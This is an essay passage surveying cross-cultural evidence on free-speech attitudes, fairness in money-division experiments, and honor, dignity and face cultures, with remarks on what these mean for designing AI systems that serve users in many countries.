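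Support for the principle of free speech varies by no more than 10 points across the six countries, but support for allowing speech that offends religion varies by 53 points. The ranking of countries from most to least permissive also depends on the type of speech. Danes are much more willing than Germans to allow insults to religion or minorities, but Germans are twice as likely as Danes to support letting the media publish security secrets.

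How strongly people in a country endorse free speech doesn't predict much about their tolerance of offensive speech either. *Free Expression Seen as Important Globally* (Poushter, Smerkovich and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew's more recent polls in 35 countries, which asked how important free speech was. Germany had the largest share answering "very important," at 87 percent, compared with 69 percent in Turkey and 62 percent in the United States. These three countries rank in a different order on tolerance of offensive speech.

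Opinions about applications can also change quickly. *Who in The World Supports Free Speech?* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2025) again covered 33 countries, with interviews in October 2024. Support in the abstract was still high in most countries, and tolerance of sensitive statements was mostly stable. But respondents in several countries, including Sweden, Poland and Israel, had become more willing to let the government prevent criticism of their own religion, according to The Future of Free Speech (2025), the Vanderbilt University think tank that published the report. In Sweden, this followed a series of public Quran burnings, which may have contributed to the change. NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds* reports that the share of Americans aged 18 to 34 who would allow insults to the flag fell from 71 to 43 percent.

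### What wording and fear do to the answers

Part of the gap comes from how vaguely pollsters state the principle. Gallup got its 96 percent by asking "Do you believe in freedom of speech?" In 1949, Gallup asked about freedom of speech for everybody, and explained that this meant letting anyone say anything at any time about the government or the country. Only half said they believed in that. Mchangama and Geer found that only about half of Americans polled in 1939 and in 2024 agreed that anybody should be able to speak on any subject at any time. Support thus falls by almost half when the question spells out an unlimited right, even if it doesn't mention communists. It seems that most people never accepted the unlimited principle, so they aren't contradicting themselves when they reject some applications of it.

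The questions about particular speech are fairly vague too. A statement "offensive to minority groups" might be a tasteless joke or a demand to expel them from the country, and two respondents who give different answers may be picturing different statements. In the 2021 survey, people chose between allowing a kind of statement and letting the government prevent it "in some circumstances," so someone who would ban only the most vicious racial abuse had to give the same answer as someone who would ban the joke. The polls therefore show that people disagree about which speech to allow, but not exactly where each person draws the line.

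Comparisons between surveys need even more care. In Japan, 14 percent of respondents to Pew's 2015 survey would allow statements offensive to minorities, compared with 62 percent in the 2021 survey. Skaaning and Krishnarajan treat this as growing support for free speech, but such a large shift in six years is hard to believe. In Lebanon, the figure rose from 1 to 39 percent. The 2021 respondents were volunteers from online panels, whereas Pew's international polls typically use nationally representative samples and interview people by phone or in person, so much of the change may come from who answered and how.

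Fear might also distort the answers, because in some countries it could be risky to tell a stranger that people should be free to attack the government or the national religion. To check, Skaaning and Krishnarajan used list experiments. In a typical list experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to see either a list of harmless statements or the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any single one. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement.

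Respondents were more tolerant of criticism of their own religion in private answers than in open ones, by 36 points in Russia and 22 points in Turkey. People in such places are therefore probably less opposed to religious criticism than the low open figures suggest. But fear of the state can't be the whole explanation, since Britons were also 17 points more tolerant in private. Hungarians were 28 points less tolerant in private.

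The second list experiment was about whether it is very important to be able to criticize the government. People in every country overstated their support when asked openly, by between 3 and 32 points, and the differences in India and Russia were among the largest. If fear of the authorities were the main problem, they would have understated it. Fear alone therefore does not easily explain Indians' relatively low support, at 67 percent, for letting people criticize the government. However, the experiment measured how important people consider such criticism, not whether they would permit it. Respondents who distrust the whole survey may also be careful about the number they give.

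### Do people hold the principle?

Someone who endorses free speech and then wants to silence a speaker may just be saying what sounds good without really holding the principle. Or she may hold it along with other values that sometimes outweigh it.

People who rate free speech highly tolerate more speech than others do, so their endorsement of the principle means something. In the Pew Research Center's 2015 survey, 60 percent of Americans who considered free speech very important would allow sexually explicit statements in public, compared with 31 percent of other Americans. Education or religion may explain some of this large difference.

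People's objections to speech also tend to reflect particular concerns. Members of minorities are less willing to permit speech that offends minorities. In the United States, 57 percent of non-white respondents would allow it, compared with 72 percent of white respondents. In Israel, 15 percent of Arabs and 39 percent of Jews would. In many countries, women are less willing than men to allow statements that offend minorities but more willing to allow statements supporting homosexual relationships. Skaaning and Krishnarajan suggest that women may want to protect disadvantaged groups, whether this requires more free speech or less. If so, women seem to be weighing free speech against another value rather than caring less about free speech in general.

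Prothro and Grigg inferred that the voters in their survey who would silence a Communist were reacting against Communism and not against free speech, since the same voters endorsed free speech in general. In 1949, Gallup asked Americans who wanted limits on free speech what those limits should be. Threats to the government or slander against it were mentioned by 45 percent, and war by 11 percent. Only 10 percent said simply that communists and Nazis should have no freedom of speech.

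However, some evidence supports the less flattering reading. The list experiment suggests that some people overstate how much they care about the freedom to criticize the government. Many people also seem most tolerant of speech that offends the other side. In Western countries, people on the left are more willing to allow insults to the flag, while people on the right are more willing to allow speech that offends minorities. In 2021, 88 percent of Trump voters in the United States said they would allow such speech, compared with 53 percent of Biden voters. Both groups might be weighing free speech against patriotism or concern for minorities, but they might also just be protecting their own side.

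A better test of support for free speech is whether people would permit speech that offends them. In France, 43 percent of people who said religion was very important in their lives would allow statements offensive to religious groups, compared with 55 percent of everyone else. Such statements are more likely to offend devout people, yet many of them would still allow them. I think this suggests that most people support the principle sincerely but not absolutely, while a minority only say they support it.

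If people only pretended to value free speech, designers of an AI system could give their endorsement little weight. But if people value it along with safety, piety and the dignity of minorities, the designers need to know how much weight people give each value, and a figure like 95 percent support for free speech doesn't measure that.

### The same choice in law

Legislators and judges have to define the limits on speech that poll respondents can leave vague. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty that most countries have joined, gives everyone the right to freedom of expression but lets states restrict it by law where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Article 20 requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, as well as advocacy of national, racial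 or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

The United States ratified the treaty in 1992 but refused to let Article 20 restrict speech that its Constitution protects. American law protects most hateful speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a case about a Ku Klux Klan leader, the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The Supreme Court has also held that the government may not ban the expression of an idea just because society finds the idea offensive. But Justia's *Maintenance of National Security and the First Amendment* notes that protecting the country may sometimes require judges to allow limits on speech that they would otherwise reject.

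Germany's constitution also guarantees free expression, but it allows limits set by general laws and by laws protecting young people and personal honor. The criminal code punishes incitement to hatred against ethnic and religious groups, and denial of the Nazi genocide, when the speech is liable to disturb the public peace. German law restricts speech more than American law does, which roughly matches the difference between German and American respondents. The polls can't show whether the laws shaped people's opinions or the opinions shaped the laws, and the history of Nazi rule probably influenced both.

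Denmark abolished its blasphemy law in 2017. But in December 2023, after a series of Quran burnings, its parliament voted 94 to 77 to ban the improper treatment of important religious texts in public, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. The ban covers acts such as burning or tearing a holy book, but people can still criticize or mock a religion in words. The government defended the law largely on grounds of national security. This fits the Danish answers in the table, where most Danes would allow offense to religion but few would put free speech ahead of security.

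European judges have had to decide how much variation of this kind a shared principle permits. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights considered *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish book for schoolchildren with a frank section on sex. The book circulated freely in much of Europe, but an English court had convicted its British publisher of obscenity. The judges said that free expression protects even ideas that "offend, shock or disturb," but they found no violation. They reasoned that European countries had no uniform conception of morals and that national authorities were better placed to judge what local conditions required, so they gave those authorities some latitude, which lawyers call the margin of appreciation.

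The Court reviews how states use this margin, and gives them much less room to restrict political speech than speech that offends morals or religion. Its case law therefore resembles the polls. Majorities in all 33 countries would allow criticism of government policy, which comes closest to general agreement, but countries differ on whether to allow speech that offends religion.

The developer of an AI system used in many countries could copy this arrangement by firmly protecting political criticism everywhere and following local standards for other speech. The system might then write a satire of a religion for a user in Denmark but decline to write one for a user in Turkey. But 27 percent of Turkish respondents would allow such offense, and the hidden answers suggest the real share is higher. A system that followed the local majority would apply a view of free speech that these people reject.

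## Experiments on dividing money: equality, equity and need

People can endorse a principle in a poll without having to act on it. To get closer to behavior, economists who study fairness give people real money to divide, often between two strangers so that the person deciding doesn't gain from the decision. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The Quarterly Journal of Economics published it in September 2026.

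The researchers hired workers through an online labor market and told them that a third person would decide most of their pay. They then paired the workers and assigned $6 to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other. The third people, whom economists call spectators, were ordinary people whom Gallup was interviewing for its World Poll. Each spectator learned why one worker had the $6 and then chose whether to move some of it to the other. Interviewers told the spectators that their choice would affect two real people, according to the preregistration that Almås and colleagues (2019) posted before they opened any data.

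A computer randomly assigned each spectator to one of three conditions, with about 20,000 people planned for each. In the luck condition, a lottery had decided who got the $6. In the merit condition, the money had gone to the more productive worker. In the efficiency condition, a lottery had again decided, but the loser received only half of any money the spectator took from the winner. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) list the choices in slides that share the paper's title.

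| Choice | Luck and merit conditions | Efficiency condition | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything as it is | $6 and $0 | $6 and $0 | 1 |
| Move some of the money | $4.50 and $1.50 | $3.60 and $1.20 | 0.5 |
| Equalize | $3 and $3 | $2 and $2 | 0 |

The last column is the difference between the two payments divided by their sum, or |x − y| / (x + y). For the middle choice, this gives (4.50 − 1.50) / 6 = 0.5 without a cost and (3.60 − 1.20) / 4.80 = 0.5 with one. A spectator can therefore create the same inequality in every condition, and the conditions differ only in the reason for the inequality or the cost of removing it.

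The researchers average these numbers for each country. An average of 0.5 could mean that every spectator chose the middle option, or that half equalized and half left one worker with nothing. The measure is a form of the Gini index, which economists also use for national incomes, but in practice the two scales aren't comparable. The study's coauthor Bertil Tungodden points out in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that a Gini of 0.6 would be extremely high for a country's incomes. In this experiment it is an unremarkable average, because the only options are 0, 0.5 and 1.

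### Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians

The researchers distinguish three views of fairness. Egalitarians divide the money equally, whatever caused the inequality. Meritocrats accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck. Libertarians accept inequality from either source if the procedure was fair. This sense of "libertarian" is narrower than the political one, since someone could let the lottery winner keep the $6 and still support a large welfare state.

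In *Attitudes to inequality*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) write the three views as formulas. To illustrate the formulas, suppose two potters pool their income. One makes 30 pots and the other 10, but through pure luck the first potter's pots sell for $1 each and the second's for $2, so they earn $30 and $20. An egalitarian would split the $50 total equally, giving each potter $25. A meritocrat would divide it in proportion to the pots each made, giving them $37.50 and $12.50. A libertarian would leave them with the $30 and $20 they earned. The meritocrat's division is the most unequal here, so the three views don't form a single scale from more equality to less.

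All three views also recommend an equal split when nobody has done anything to earn the money. Many early experiments used unearned money, and participants' willingness to share it looked like a general dislike of inequality. Researchers could not see the disagreement between the views until they gave participants a reason to treat the recipients differently.

Each spectator in the 60-country study made only one decision, so the researchers usually can't tell which view a particular spectator holds. Someone who equalizes after a lottery could be an egalitarian or a meritocrat, and someone who leaves the better worker with $6 could be a meritocrat or a libertarian. But the researchers can estimate how common each view is, because random assignment makes the people in different conditions alike on average.

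Suppose 30 percent of a country's spectators accept some inequality in the luck condition and 75 percent accept some in the merit condition. The 30 percent who accept it even after a lottery count as libertarians. The 25 percent who equalize even when one worker performed better count as egalitarians. The estimated share of meritocrats is the difference between 75 and 30, or 45 percent.

This calculation assumes that people understand the question and that nobody accepts inequality from luck while rejecting it from performance. If everyone in a country flipped a coin to decide whether to equalize, half would accept inequality in each condition, and the formula would give 50 percent libertarians, 50 percent egalitarians and no meritocrats. Confusion or carelessness can therefore look like principled disagreement with meritocracy, which makes a low share of meritocrats harder to interpret than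 a high one.

The label "meritocrat" is also fairly loose here. Under equity, each worker's share would depend on how much they had produced, but in the merit condition it mattered only who had produced more. Giving $6 to one worker and nothing to the other is disproportionate if the first produced only slightly more. A person who believes in proportional pay might well choose $4.50 and $1.50, and the method counts her as a meritocrat along with someone who thinks the winner should take everything.

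### Countries disagree mostly about luck

Across all the countries, spectators accepted much more inequality when performance had caused it. According to the 2020 slides, merit raised average inequality by 0.259 compared with luck, about the same as if 26 of every 100 spectators had switched from equalizing to leaving one worker with everything. Making redistribution costly raised inequality by only 0.050, and inequality increased in only about a third of the countries. Most spectators gave much less weight to the cost of redistribution, which economists have often used to justify inequality, than to who had earned the money.

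Countries agree only partly about performance and disagree much more about luck. The slides plot country averages on a scale from about 0.2 to 0.8 for the luck condition and from about 0.6 to 0.9 for the merit condition. The next table shows how eight of the 60 countries rank. In the first two columns of figures, the country ranked 1 is the one whose spectators left the least inequality. In the last column, it is the one where performance made the most difference.

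| Country | Inequality after a lottery | Inequality after performance | Difference that performance made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Canada | 2 | 42 | 1 |
| Jordan | 4 | 19 | 10 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 11 |
| Germany | 37 | 29 | 33 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 | 58 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 60 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 59 |

When a lottery decided who got the money, Norwegian spectators left the least inequality and Chinese spectators left the most. Most people in China and India opposed redistributing the lottery winner's money, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release about the published study. When performance decided instead, the inequality that Chinese spectators left rose by only about 0.02.

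Bangladesh and China are next to each other in the last column for nearly opposite reasons. Chinese spectators mostly left the money alone in both conditions, while Bangladeshis equalized more than anyone else when one worker had performed better. Describing both countries only as unmeritocratic would obscure that China leans libertarian and Bangladesh egalitarian. Jordan fits poorly into a simple contrast between the West and everyone else, since Jordanians accepted less inequality from luck than Germans or Americans did.

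Small differences in rank mean little, because most countries had just over 1,000 respondents, or roughly 330 per condition, and chance could move a country's average by about 0.05 in either direction. The figures in the slides may also differ slightly from those in the published paper. Neither problem comes close to explaining the large contrasts, such as the one between Norway and China after a lottery.

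Richer countries tend to have a larger share of meritocrats. The correlation between the estimated share and the logarithm of national income per person is 0.62. Almås and colleagues point out that causation could run in either direction. People may support institutions that reward performance because they already hold meritocratic views, or they may come to see such institutions as fair because they grew up with them.

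An earlier experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden compared Norway and the United States using almost the same design. Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in every condition. The two countries had similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States had more libertarians and Norway had more egalitarians. Americans may therefore tolerate a large gap between rich and poor less because they care more about merit than because they are more willing to accept inequality that results from luck.

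Given these results, an AI system that has to divide a prize and knows that one person did better work can expect people in most countries to accept a less equal split than they would after a lottery. After a lottery, an instruction to be fair is not enough for the system to decide whether to leave the winner's money alone, because Norwegians and Chinese people would tend to expect opposite answers.

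### Beliefs about why some people are rich

The researchers told the spectators what had caused the inequality between the two workers. Outside the experiment, people have to decide for themselves whether the rich got their money through work, luck, family connections or crime. Two meritocrats who agree about what is fair can therefore support opposite tax policies. One thinks the rich worked harder and wants to leave their income alone, while the other thinks they were born lucky and wants to redistribute it.

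Almås and colleagues measured these beliefs separately, for example by asking people how much they agreed that the rich in their country are richer mainly because they have had more luck. Worldwide, people thought luck played a greater role than merit in causing inequality. People who blamed inequality on luck, family background, crime or selfishness wanted more redistribution, and people who attributed it to hard work wanted less. According to the 2020 slides, these beliefs were uncorrelated with the choices people made as spectators, so people who dislike inequality caused by luck don't seem more likely to believe that luck is its main cause.

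Evidence about whether the rich were lucky or hardworking should matter more to meritocrats than to egalitarians, who want to redistribute either way. Harrs and Sterba (2025) found this pattern in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, which combined money experiments with surveys in the United States and five European countries. Beliefs about merit strongly predicted which policies meritocrats supported, but were less predictive for everyone else. Better information about the causes of wealth could therefore settle some political arguments between meritocrats, but it would help less in arguments between a meritocrat and an egalitarian.

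Almås and colleagues (2022) say that the evidence is consistent with a self-serving bias, in which people explain inequality in ways that make them feel better about their own position. Such a bias would make the factual disagreement harder to resolve.

### Reluctance to interfere

Chinese spectators made surprisingly little distinction between luck and performance, given that China selected senior officials by examination for centuries and a single exam still largely determines who gets into its best universities. *Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban, 2025) reports that when people in China were asked directly which causes of inequality are fair, they rated hard work and talent as much fairer than luck. Their views resembled those of Americans. They also supported government redistribution about as much as Germans did, and substantially more than Americans did.

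One possible explanation is that many Chinese spectators had a view about fairness but didn't want to impose it on two strangers. In the 60-country study, anyone who preferred not to interfere left one worker with $6 and the other with nothing, as a libertarian would. *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?* (Belguise, Huang and Mo, 2023) tested this explanation with 337 students at elite Chinese universities and 233 at elite French ones.

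Half of the students started from a division that gave the winner 12 units of money and the loser none, while the other half started from 7 and 5. If Chinese students wanted a very unequal outcome, those who started from 7 and 5 should have moved money to the winner, but they almost never chose 12 and 0. The Chinese students kept their starting division in 34 percent of their decisions, compared with 16 percent for the French.

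The researchers then removed the decisions in which students had kept the starting division. Before that, French students gave the loser 0.52 units less after a performance contest than after a lottery, and Chinese students gave 0.12 less, too small a difference to distinguish from zero. Afterward, the differences were 0.83 for the French and 0.39 for the Chinese. In the remaining decisions, Chinese students did distinguish merit from luck, though less than half as strongly as French students.

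Removing these decisions can bias the comparison, as Belguise and colleagues acknowledge. If intervening is more uncomfortable for Chinese students, those who did it anyway may have been unusually upset by the inequality. The procedure also differed, because the French students had to click on the slider that divided the money before they could continue and the Chinese students did not. This may have made it easier for the Chinese students to leave the division unchanged.

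Most of the Chinese students who did nothing were still probably not libertarians. A libertarian should be equally content with either starting division, but fewer Chinese students kept the starting division in every scenario when it was 12 and 0. They seem to have weighed their discomfort about interfering against the unfairness of leaving one worker with nothing. Children of small business owners were about 20 percentage points less likely to keep the starting division than children of agricultural workers. Belguise and colleagues suggest that people who grow up around private business are more used to making decisions and taking responsibility for them. This is plausible, but their evidence is a correlation among students at top universities, who may not be much like the Chinese public.

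Reluctance to interfere can also be a moral view. A spectator may think that a stranger has no right to take money from someone who won it under the announced rules, or that redistribution is the government's job. The second view would explain why people in China support government redistribution but let the lottery winner keep the $6. If so, people in Norway and China disagree partly about who may correct an unfair outcome, and less than it seems about which outcomes are unfair.

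The distinction matters for AI systems that learn values from people's choices. A system trained on the Chinese students' decisions could infer that they like inequality when the starting split is 12 and 0 and near-equality when it is 7 and 5, even though in many cases they only prefer not to change the split.

### Different kinds of luck

A lottery is an unusual form of luck, because both workers have the same chance of winning and nobody has cheated. Someone can reasonably think both that the winner of a fair lottery should keep the prize and that it is unfair for children to inherit very different chances in life.

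Belguise and colleagues included two scenarios that were more like the second case. In one, the winner had completed more tasks, but only after the researchers had arbitrarily chosen that worker to receive some tutoring. In the other, the researchers had arbitrarily put an obstacle in the loser's way. Chinese and French students both gave the loser more in these scenarios than after either a pure lottery or a contest without such interference. They apparently thought a rigged contest was worse than no contest. They also gave the loser more when the winner had completed only one extra task, so students in both countries cared about details that the 60-country study did not vary.

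People may also disagree about whether luck exists. Tungodden told Science Norway that some cultures don't recognize luck and see a purpose behind every event. A spectator who believes this might see the lottery result as a sign that the winner was supposed to have the money. She and a Norwegian would then disagree about why the winner won, even if both thought people should keep what they deserve. The researchers plan to study whether religious beliefs explain some of the differences between countries, but for now this is only a possibility.

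An equal split may not reflect an egalitarian view, either. *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour* argues that a meritocrat who doesn't know whether a worker won through performance or luck may divide the money equally to avoid a large mistake. The 60-country study reduces this problem by telling spectators the cause, but a spectator who doubted the interviewer might still split the money equally to hedge.

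The three types therefore describe what people do in a particular situation better than what they believe. Still, some differences between countries probably come from rival conceptions of fairness. The contrast between Americans and Norwegians is hard to explain otherwise, since both groups faced identical choices and responded strongly to performance. The figures for China and India are less certain.

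### Fairness among children

If conceptions of fairness differ between cultures, children should acquire them as they grow up. *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello, 2015) compared children in Germany with children of the Samburu, who are herders in Kenya, and the Hai||om, who live partly by hunting and gathering in Namibia. Pairs of children worked together for a reward, with one contributing more than the other, and then divided it. The German children divided it in close proportion to what each had contributed. The Samburu children took no account of contribution. The Hai||om children took only a little account of it and shared more equally than the other two groups.

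The Samburu give authority to elders, and the Hai||om have a strong tradition of sharing, so the children's choices may reflect how the adults around them distribute things. But we can't determine from a comparison of three communities which of the many differences between them is responsible.

Children's views of fairness also vary within a single country. According to the review by Almås and colleagues (2022), most Norwegian fifth graders are egalitarians, but most children from seventh grade on are meritocrats. At 15, Norwegians from families with low income and little education are more likely to equalize than other teenagers. But the two groups were equally selfish when they could keep money for themselves. The poorer teenagers seem to have had a different idea of what was fair, not simply to have been more generous.

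Some experiments show that experience can change these views. In one study from the same review, researchers in the United States randomly assigned children aged three and four to a full-time preschool, a program that taught parents to teach them at home, or neither. More than two years later, the children who had gone to preschool were more egalitarian than those who had received neither. In another experiment, people who had lost a tournament later gave more money to losers in similar situations. People's answers in a money experiment therefore probably depend partly on what has happened to them recently.

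Adults in different places also apply different standards when dividing money between children. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to equalize payments between two children who had done the same task, when only one had received money. The Norwegians were much more likely to do so. Tungodden describes people's views as starting "on day one," although the people deciding in this experiment were adults. Children in Shanghai and Norway are therefore likely to experience different treatment, which may help explain the views they later hold.

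### The missing claim of need

Spectators in the 60-country study didn't know which worker was poorer, so the study can't measure support for distribution according to need. But need may still have affected the results. A spectator who thinks money should go to whoever needs it most might well split the money equally after seeing one worker with $6 and another with nothing, and the researchers would count that as evidence of egalitarianism.

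The classic evidence on need comes from hypothetical cases. Murphy-Berman, Berman and colleagues (1984) asked students in India and the United States how a company should divide money between a worker who had performed very well and one in financial difficulty. Indian students favored the needy worker more than American students did. The researchers later compared Hong Kong and Indonesia and also found disagreement over whether merit or need was the fairer rule.

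These findings appear to conflict with the results for India in the 60-country study, where spectators left a great deal of inequality after a lottery. Indians could consistently hold both views if they think that a worker in real difficulty has a claim on others but a stranger who merely lost a lottery does not. Students in the early 1980s may also have had different views from the Indian public in 2018, or people may be more generous with an imaginary company's money.

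Dividing money by need also requires more information than the other rules do. A spectator can split money equally without knowing anything about the two workers, and can reward performance if she knows how much each produced. To divide it by need, she has to know about their debts, illnesses and dependents, and then decide which of these are the employer's responsibility. Experimenters who want a clean comparison tend to leave such details out, which may be one reason the best evidence on fairness covers luck and merit much better than need.

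### Small stakes and large samples

Older experiments on fairness mostly used students at the researchers' own universities. The 60-country study largely avoids this problem because Gallup drew samples representing each country's population. But the studies that explain its results used much narrower samples. The evidence on reluctance to interfere comes from 570 elite students, and the evidence on children in Kenya and Namibia comes from particular communities that can't represent whole countries.

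The stakes are also small, at $6 adjusted for each country's prices. Spectators might take more care if they were dividing a year's wages, and they might feel less free to equalize if the winner could complain. They are also dividing money between people they will never meet, so the experiment excludes personal relationships and reputation, which affect many real decisions about money.

Even so, the choices people make in the experiment are related to their political opinions. Spectators who left less inequality between the two workers wanted more redistribution in their own country, and spectators in countries with more income inequality left more inequality between the workers. Harrs and Sterba found that egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians differ widely in their support for tax and welfare policies. Fehr and Wu (2026) give examples of fairness affecting behavior directly, such as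 workers who put in less effort after a pay cut they consider unfair.

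## Studies of insult, retaliation and forgiveness in honor, dignity and face cultures

Reputation matters a great deal when one person insults another, but experiments in which strangers divide money leave it out. Psychologists often distinguish honor, dignity and face cultures to explain why people respond differently to insults. Leung and Cohen (2011), in *Within- and between-culture variation*, argue that each kind of culture has its own logic, which differs in whether a person's worth is inalienable or depends on other people. The three are ideal types, simplified models that no real society matches exactly.

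In an honor culture, people must claim and defend their worth, and others must recognize it. In a dignity culture, people assume that everyone has equal worth that nobody can take away. In a face culture, worth depends on how others regard a person's place in the group, and people keep it by fulfilling their roles, staying humble and avoiding open conflict. Avoiding conflict can also be a reason to withhold an embarrassing truth. Researchers usually associate honor with the Mediterranean, the Middle East, Latin America and the American South, dignity with North America and northwestern Europe, and face with East Asia.

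Suppose a salesman named Paul falsely tells a staff meeting that his colleague Victor lied about his sales figures. By the logic of honor, Victor should challenge Paul immediately, in front of the same people. If he keeps quiet, they may conclude that the accusation is true, or that anyone can abuse Victor and get away with it.

By the logic of dignity, Paul's accusation does not make Victor any less honest. Victor can calmly show people the figures, and he can complain to the company if the accusation costs him money, but a shouting match would be beneath him. By the logic of face, Paul has disrupted the meeting and embarrassed both Victor and the manager. Shouting back would make this worse, so Victor should stay composed and let the manager rebuke Paul, perhaps in private.

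People who follow any of these logics can condemn Paul and agree that Victor deserves respect. But Victor's silence might look like cowardice to someone from an honor culture and like self-control to someone from a dignity culture. Victor, or an AI system drafting his reply, couldn't tell from an instruction to be respectful whether to answer Paul in front of everyone.

People may also differ over which insults need an answer. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, describes an experiment in which participants received negative or neutral feedback from a recruiter and then worked alone on a task for a prize. Turkish participants persisted longer after the recruiter called them liars, while Americans from dignity-culture areas persisted longer after the recruiter criticized their writing. Both groups seem to have wanted to restore their standing, but different attacks prompted them to do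 so.

### Why a small insult can matter

*Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996), by Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, reports the best-known experiments on honor, which compared American students from the North and the South. The researchers trace Southern honor to herding. A herd is much easier to steal than a field of wheat. Where the law is weak or far away, a herder's best protection is a reputation for punishing anyone who crosses him, so it is risky for him to ignore even a small affront.

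Many settlers of the South came from lawless herding regions on the fringes of Britain, and frontier conditions gave them reasons to keep their old habits. Cohen and colleagues think these norms outlasted herding because men still expect others to think less of them if they back down. They accept that some evidence supports heat, poverty or the history of slavery as explanations for Southern violence, but consider honor the best single explanation.

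Cohen and Nisbett had earlier found that white Southern men were no more likely than others to agree with general statements in favor of violence, but were more likely to approve of a man punching a drunk stranger who had bumped into him and his wife. Homicide records show a similar pattern. White men in the South had higher homicide rates than those in the North for killings that grew out of arguments and conflicts, but not for killings during robberies or burglaries. Northerners and Southerners therefore seem to disagree less about violence in general than about whether an insult justifies it.

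### Insulted students in a hallway

The researchers recruited white male students at the University of Michigan for three experiments, with 83, 173 and 148 participants. They counted students as Southern if they had lived in the South for at least six years. Each student took a form down a narrow hallway, where an actor was working at a file cabinet. As the student came back, the actor slammed the drawer, bumped him with his shoulder and called him an "asshole." Nobody insulted the students in the control groups.

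In the first experiment, students then wrote an ending to a story in which one man keeps making passes at another man's fiancée. In the second, the researchers took saliva samples to measure cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, and testosterone, which is associated with aggression and dominance. In the third, a second actor, who was 6 feet 3 inches tall and weighed 250 pounds, walked straight toward the student in a space where only one of them could pass. The actor estimated how close the student came before giving way.

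| Result | Insulted Southerners | Other Southerners | Insulted Northerners | Other Northerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with an injury or a threat | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Average rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Average rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Distance before giving way | 37 inches | 108 inches | 59 inches | 75 inches |

The third experiment also tested whether students thought the insult had damaged their reputations. Students met another person and guessed how that person would rate them on qualities such as courage and manliness. Southerners whom the actor had insulted in front of that person expected lower ratings, averaging 3.05 out of 5, compared with 3.48 for other Southerners. The insult hardly changed what Northerners expected. The insulted Southerners didn't rate themselves lower, which fits the idea that an insult threatens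 a man's honor by changing what others think of him.

### How well the results hold up

Textbooks tend to make these experiments sound more conclusive than they were. Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019) finds that a textbook Nisbett helped write leaves out most of the failures reported in the original paper. In the first experiment, 65 percent of insulted Northerners looked more amused than angry, while 85 percent of insulted Southerners looked at least as angry as amused. The later experiments gave weak and inconsistent results for emotion. Cohen and colleagues suggest this was because the students had to chew gum and keep quiet, but they admit they came up with this explanation afterward.

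The insult had no special effect on Southerners on several other measures. It didn't make them accept stronger electric shocks to look tough, expect more fights in ambiguous situations or give more macho answers on questionnaires. Most results also changed little depending on whether anyone had witnessed the insult, which is a problem for a theory about reputation. Cohen and colleagues think this was because the witnesses were strangers whom the students would never see again.

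The hormone results are also statistically weak. The researchers compared insulted Southerners with the average of the other three groups. For cortisol, that average rise was (42 + 33 + 39) / 3 = 38 percent, and the insulted Southerners' rise was 41 percentage points larger. But students varied so much that chance alone would produce a result this strong about 3 times in 100. The paper's appendix lists 27 measures, so we would expect one or two to reach the usual standard of 5 in 100 even if the insult had no special effect on Southerners. About seven did, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them, though it could explain some of the weaker results.

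According to Replication Index, only the hallway confrontation produced a clear result. Even there, part of the large change among Southerners comes from how polite they were when nobody had insulted them. Insulted Southerners came only about 21 inches closer to the second actor than insulted Northerners did.

Replication Index also criticizes the researchers for saying that the insult affected only matters of honor, without testing whether the measures that showed an effect differed from those that didn't. This is only partly fair, because Cohen and colleagues did run such a test in the first experiment and found that the insult affected responses to the story about the fiancée differently from responses to a neutral story about an ambulance. They reported no such test for the shocks or the ambiguous situations.

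In 2019, Replication Index reported no known attempts to repeat the experiments. Cohen and colleagues had recommended repeating them at a Southern university, because Southerners were a minority at Michigan, which might have made them more sensitive. The surveys and homicide records are therefore better evidence of a regional difference than the hormone measurements, but less direct evidence that an insult causes it.

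### Honor around the Mediterranean

Cross and Uskul (2022) note that cultural psychologists had until recently paid little attention to Turkey, although anthropologists had long written about honor in the region. *Are Mediterranean societies “cultures of honor?”* (Vignoles, Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people in supposed honor, dignity and face cultures hold the matching values. The first study covered 2,942 students in 11 societies. Students rated 22 statements, such as that people should not let others insult their family, once for themselves and once for most people in their society.

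The table shows the average scores for honor and face. Zero is the average of the five regions, and higher scores mean stronger endorsement.

| Region | Honor, as society's view | Honor, as own view | Face, as society's view | Face, as own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East and North Africa (Turkey, Lebanon, Egypt) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Southeast Europe (Greece, Greek Cypriots) | 0.06 | -0.27 | -0.21 | -0.48 |
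| Latin Europe (Spain, Italy) | -0.17 | -0.53 | -0.19 | 0.00 |
| Anglo-Western (United Kingdom, United States) | -0.24 | -0.10 | -0.06 | -0.03 |
| East Asia (Japan, South Korea) | -0.46 | 0.09 | 0.38 | -0.22 |

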